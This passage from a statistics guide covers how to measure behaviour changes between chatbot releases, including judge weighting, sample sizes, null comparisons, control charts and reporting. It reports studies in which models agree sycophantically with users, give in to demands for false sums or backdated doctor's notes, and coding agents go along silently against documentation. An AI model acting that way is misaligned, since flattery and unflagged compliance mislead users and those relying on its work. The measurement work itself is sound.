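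The weight w depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. The best value is the covariance of the two sets of labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and a true rate of 12%, this is about 0.43. Suppose that people find sycophancy in 39 of 300 responses (13%), while the judge flags 26% of those 300 and 24% of all 10,000. The estimate is then

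13 + 0.43 × (24 − 26) = 12.1%

A more accurate judge reduces the margin of error more. With a true rate of 12%, the 300 human labels alone would give a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. Adding 10,000 labels from this judge reduces it to 3.0, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 would reduce it to 2.0. With a weight of 1, which some simple versions of the method use, adding the weaker judge's labels would increase the margin to 4.1 points.

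The formula works even if the judge is biased or more accurate on one version than the other, as long as each version has its own random sample of human labels. In the example where a warmer style lowered the specificity to 0.80, the judge would flag more of the new version's responses both in the labelled sample and overall, so its extra false alarms would largely cancel out and the estimate would stay close to the true rate of 12%. If people had labelled only the old version's responses, the analyst couldn't tell those false alarms from a real increase.

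## Running repeated comparisons and reporting them

Developers replace their models several times a year, so one comparison soon goes out of date. Analysts who track a behaviour across releases need a procedure that gives comparable results each time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users complain about version B of a chatbot because it keeps writing "let's unpack that", which they don't remember from version A. The analyst would work in this order:

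1. Write down the claim, the measure, the baseline and the smallest change that matters. Here the claim is that B uses the phrase in a larger share of its responses to questions about personal problems than A does. The measure is the share of responses that contain "let's unpack that" or "let's unpack this", not counting advice about luggage. The baseline is A, and the smallest change that matters is one percentage point.
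2. Fix the prompts and settings.
3. Collect responses from both versions in the same period, alternating between them.
4. Collect a second sample from A for a null comparison.
5. Analyse the results as planned.
6. Repeat the comparison on new prompts.

The third step matters because a model's stored responses also depend on the servers and software in use when they were collected. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The model gave more money to founders from elite universities both times, but the premium in 2026 was about four fifths of what it had been in 2025. The cause is unknown. If an analyst had compared a new model's 2026 responses with GPT-4.1's 2025 responses,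 part of the difference would have come from this shift.

### How many responses to collect

For two independent groups of responses, the number needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 stands for a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%,

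n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 responses per version.

These figures assume independent responses. With ten responses to each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9, so the analyst would need about 4,400 responses per version. Giving both versions the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because a prompt that elicits the phrase from one version will often elicit it from the other. In the example, the analyst chooses 2,400 prompts with one response from each version.

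### Miller's error bars

Much current practice comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary set, and gives five main recommendations:

- Report a standard error with every score.
- Allow for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, this raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34.
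- Reduce random variation by asking each question several times, or by using the model's token probabilities instead of a sampled answer.
- Compare two models question by question.
- Calculate in advance what size of difference the test can detect.

For paired comparisons, Miller's sample-size formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The smallest difference worth detecting is δ, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. The random variation in a model's answers to the same question is σ², and K is the number of answers per question.

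In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, δ is 3 percentage points and σ² is zero, which gives 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000, but that is too few for many comparisons of sampled replies. Setting σ² to zero is right only if the scores contain no randomness, as with token probabilities. Elsewhere Miller uses a σ² of 1/6 for sampled yes-or-no scores. With that value, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions with one answer per question, or 1,260 with ten.

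Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's probabilities of answering "true" are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

Later work has filled several gaps. Bowyer and colleagues showed that Miller's normal approximation is unreliable in small tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the formulas from two models to many. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects p-values across every pairwise comparison, including those a user might not want to report. *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides Bayesian models for tests with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different groups.

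### The null comparison

An error bar can be too narrow if the calculation leaves out a source of variation. A null comparison checks for this by treating two samples from the same version as if they came from different versions.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained variants of two small open models on different amounts of harmful advice, then asked each variant every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two samples from one variant typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 variants, which is the 5% expected by chance. If it had excluded zero for 10, the intervals would have been too narrow.

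A single null comparison can't show whether 5% of intervals exclude zero. An analyst with only two versions can collect several samples from the old one, or run the null comparison on many words at once.

A null comparison usually draws both samples from the same set-up, so it can miss differences between set-ups. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different server instances, its results varied by up to about 3 points. The reasoning setting can matter far more. One model trained on 75% harmful advice showed no detectable change with reasoning switched on, but gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions 30 points less often with reasoning switched off. If users can change that setting, the analyst should test both model versions at more than one reasoning level.

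Kaplan also broke down the variability by source. The judge model, which labelled the answers, accounted for only 2% to 16% of it, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

A finding of no change is useful only if the analyst also states how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the phrase "let's unpack that", an interval from −0.3 to 0.6 percentage points would rule out a change as large as one point. If the interval ran from −0.8 to 1.5, the analyst would have to report that the test was too small to rule out a change of that size.

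### Results for the phrase

| Comparison | First sample | Second sample | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A again | 24 of 2,400 (1.0%) | 27 of 2,400 (1.1%) | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| A with B | 24 of 2,400 (1.0%) | 50 of 2,400 (2.1%) | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| A with B, new prompts | 27 of 2,400 (1.1%) | 46 of 2,400 (1.9%) | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.4) |
| A with B, all prompts | 51 of 4,800 (1.1%) | 96 of 4,800 (2.0%) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.4) |

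On the first set of prompts, the phrase appeared only in B's response 44 times and only in A's 18 times (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.001). The rise also appears on the new prompts. The analyst can combine the two sets because the phrase came from users' complaints, not from a keyword list based on the first set.

The analyst then checks other explanations. The phrase appears 101 times across 96 of B's responses, so no single response supplies most of the uses. B also uses it more often than A in each topic group. B's responses are 20% longer, but even if the number of responses with the phrase grew in proportion to length, A's 51 would become only 61.

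The evidence for a rise is good, but the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the analyst can't say whether the rise reaches one point, the smallest that would matter.

### A mixed-effects model

A study with several topics, kinds of prompt and repeated questions needs an analysis that accounts for all of them together. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effects of interest while giving each question its own baseline.

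They took questions about images that five models had answered correctly, and had a user assert a wrong answer. The user stated it without support, called it a belief, expressed complete conviction, claimed expertise, or said that everyone agreed. This happened either in the same message as the question (single-turn) or after the model had answered (multi-turn). Judges labelled 13,548 responses to 388 questions, or items, from four datasets. In the notation of the statistics program R, the regression is

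sycophantic ~ model\*turn + dataset\*turn + condition\*turn + (1|item)

An asterisk means that the regression includes both factors and their interaction, so the effect of one can depend on the other. Written out, with p as the probability of a sycophantic response, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = intercept + model + dataset + condition + turn + model × turn + dataset × turn + condition × turn + u_item

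The last term describes how much more or less sycophancy an item produces than average, and follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its estimated variance was 2.745. The logistic distribution has a fixed variance of 3.29, so differences between items accounted for 2.745 / (2.745 + 3.29), or 45%, of the variation that the other terms left unexplained. An analysis that treated all 13,548 responses as independent would have ignored these differences.

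Pooling results across settings can also hide interactions. In single-turn tests, the odds of sycophancy were 1.47 times as high when the user claimed expertise as when the user cited a consensus, but in multi-turn tests they were only 0.49 times as high. An analyst who pooled the two settings would have found a ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.06, and seen no clear difference.

Readers need the plain rates as well as the odds ratios. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of sycophancy in the regression were about 41 times higher in single-turn than in multi-turn tests. The plain rates were 37.1% and 10.9%, which correspond to an odds ratio of 4.9. The regression compares responses to the same item under the same kind of pressure, while the plain rates mix easy and hard cases.

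The regression has no interaction between model and condition, so it assumes that the five kinds of pressure have the same relative strength for every model. That was not quite true, because two models were more sycophantic towards a consensus than towards an expert.

For a comparison of versions with several responses per prompt, a suitable model is

phrase ~ version\*topic + (1 + version|prompt)

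The last part lets the change between versions differ from prompt to prompt. If the analyst leaves "version" out of it, the interval for the change will usually be too narrow for a claim about prompts outside the test.

Islam and colleagues also tested four wordings of each kind of pressure. The unsupported statement led to sycophantic answers in 47% of cases with one wording and 68% with another. A tracking study should therefore include several wordings.

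### False alarms and slow drift

If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 releases of a model whose behaviour never changes, using a significance cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tracking several behaviours increases the chance further. The corrections for testing many words also work for testing many releases.

Comparing each release only with the one before can also miss a slow drift. Suppose the share of responses containing "let's unpack that" rises by 0.2 percentage points in each of five releases, from 1.0% to 2.0%. With 2,400 responses per version, and treating the samples as independent, each step has only a 7% to 10% chance of reaching significance. Comparing the last release with the version before all five has about an 80% chance.

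The remedy is an anchor, an early version that stays in every comparison. The analyst compares each release with its predecessor to see what the latest update changed, and with the anchor to see how much the behaviour has changed overall. Rerunning the anchor each time also checks the set-up. If the anchor's rate also jumps, the likely cause is the server, the software or the judge. A hosted anchor can change, as Facchini found, so an open-weight model on the analyst's own computer is a useful second anchor.

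A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows the results of many releases together. It plots each result around a centre line, with limits that chance will rarely cross. If the anchor's rate is 1%, the expected count in 2,400 responses is 24, and the usual upper limit is

24 + 3 × √(2,400 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 38.6

A count of 39 or more raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, each release has about a 0.3% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 20 releases is about 6%. Version B's count of 50 is well above the limit.

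This chart is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rose to 1.2% and stayed there, an alarm would take about 25 releases on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small excesses:

C_new = max(0, C_old + count − 24 − 2.4)

The 2.4 is an allowance for chance, set at half the rise in the count that the analyst wants to detect. With an alarm at 20, the chart would detect the rise to 1.2% in only about eight releases. Counts of 30, 27, 31, 29, 33, 28 and 32 would trigger the alarm at the seventh release, although none comes near 39.

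The centre line needs more than one sample of the anchor, because 24 uses in 2,400 responses could come from a true rate between about 0.7% and 1.5%. If repeated anchor samples vary more than the formula implies, the analyst should set wider limits based on the observed variation.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

A study of human writing shows how misleading year-to-year comparisons can be. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, published between 1982 and 2026. They measured the distance between two years with Burrows's Delta:

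Δ = average of |z₁ − z₂| over all function words

Function words are words such as "of" and "the" that carry little subject matter. For each word, z is how many standard deviations its frequency in a given year is from its average over all years.

The conference's style changed more between 2016 and 2026 than over any of the other 33 ten-year spans. The distance was 1.365, and the next largest was 1.124, between 1982 and 1992. Someone who compared only neighbouring years would have concluded that the style had become more stable, because the typical distance between them fell from 0.87 before 2021 to 0.76 from 2021 onward, and the step from 2022 to 2023 was the smallest in the conference's history.

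To treat all years equally, Kosch and colleagues drew 29 papers per year, the number in the smallest year, and averaged over 60 draws. Part of each yearly distance is noise, because even two samples of 29 papers from the same year would be some distance apart. Small steps in the same direction add up over a decade, unlike these random differences, which mostly cancel out.

The record also depends partly on a single year. Every recent step except the one to 2026 was among the five smallest, and Kosch and colleagues treat the 2026 results as provisional until results from a later year confirm them.

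A program given only function words distinguished papers from before and after 2024 with a score of 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a kind of null comparison, the researchers also moved the dividing line to 2014, where they expected no break, and the score was only 0.581.

The apparent decline of phrases shared by many papers in recent years was an error. Some of those phrases came from the publisher's copyright notice, which the text files contained far more often in some years than in others. Chatbot outputs can contain similar material, such as a standard safety notice, which an analyst should remove before counting or count separately.

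### Low-cost tests for every release

Regular tracking can be inexpensive. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) uses the same fixed, public prompts to test models from many companies, and the tests can be repeated whenever a new model appears. Tests through an API cost a median of three cents per model, and tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

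Parikh codes results in three ways. If the prompt allows only a short fixed answer, a program looks for an exact match. For open answers, a person reads a sample and defines the behaviours, several language models label all the transcripts using those definitions, and a person labels some of them without seeing the models' labels. In a study of models under social pressure, agreement between the models and the person (kappa) was between 0.80 and 0.87 for all but one of the reported behaviours. The exception was whether a model cites its own nature or rules, with a kappa of 0.54. For agents, a program compares what the agent did with what it told the user.

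The tests produced four main findings:

- When asked to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries.
- Adding "right?" to a statement made some models up to 32 points more likely to agree than a neutral question did, and others up to 32 points less likely. Within each model family, the effect moved from more agreement to less over successive generations. Adding "maybe?" instead increased agreement in all 45 models.
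- In scenes where a user insisted on a false sum or begged for a backdated doctor's note, for example, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time. How they gave in or held firm depended partly on the company.
- When users insisted on something that a project's documentation contradicted, some coding agents always went along without mentioning it and others never did.

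The trends across many models are more reliable than the results for individual ones. The test of "right?" used 20 decisions, so completely reversing one of them would move a model's result by 5 points. Parikh reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in one coding program and six of six in another. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.18 for that difference, so it is unclear whether the program had an effect.

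Parikh acknowledges that each behaviour has only one wording and that the interface tests ran with reasoning switched off where possible. Kaplan's results suggest that this setting could matter a great deal. Public prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, so an analyst can add fresh prompts at each release and give them to the anchor too. If a new version improves on the old prompts but not on the fresh ones, it may have been trained on the old ones.

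### When the old version is gone

Companies often retire models within a year or two. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the 15 models it names were no longer available on 17 August 2026. Those ten included four of the eight models in its main results, although the results were only about ten weeks old.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that in 41.6% of those mentions, the model's retirement date was within two years of the paper's publication. According to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), a third of papers that use closed models depend on one that has already been shut down. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, so there may be little time to collect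 a last sample.

Saving raw outputs is the best protection because they allow checks that a table of averages alone does not. The August audit used 293 saved outputs to check the original analysis without running the models again. Some prompts had been tested more than once, and the choice of which results to keep changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the overall share of perfectly repeatable results from 27.6% to 20.5%. When the prompts were resampled, the model in last place stayed there 99% of the time, while each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time.

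If the full text of the responses is stored, an analyst can also search it later for a phrase that nobody noticed at the time. But stored responses cover only the prompts that were run, so it is worth including a wider range of prompts than the current question requires.

Each response needs a record of its prompt, settings and date, and of the model name the provider returned. Facchini did not save the returned names in 2025 and later had to identify the models from the collection program and, for three of the four, billing records. Requesting a dated snapshot helps, but often none exists. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found one for only five of the 41 models it tested, and recorded the returned name for the others.

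### Writing the claim

For "let's unpack that", the results support the claim on the left but not the one on the right.

| Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|
| On 4,800 questions about personal problems, version B used "let's unpack that" or "let's unpack this" in 2.0% of its responses and version A in 1.1%. The rise is 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.4), and longer responses do not explain it. | The update has doubled the chatbot's therapy-speak. |

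The ratio between the versions could be from 1.4 to 2.6, so "doubled" is too precise. "Therapy-speak" describes a whole style, but the analyst counted only one phrase. The overstated claim also doesn't say what kind of question the chatbot was asked, so readers may assume that it talks this way on unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets.

A report of a version comparison should state:

- the claim, the smallest change that matters, and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the data
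- the exact model names, collection dates and settings
- where the prompts came from, how many there were, and how many responses each received
- the rules for counting or rating, and how well any judge agreed with people
- the raw counts and totals for both versions
- the size of the change with its interval, and the result of the null comparison
- how many words, behaviours and releases the analyst tested, including those that showed no change
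- whether a few texts supply most of the cases, and how response length affects the result
- which responses the analyst excluded or combined, and whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion
- where readers can find the raw outputs
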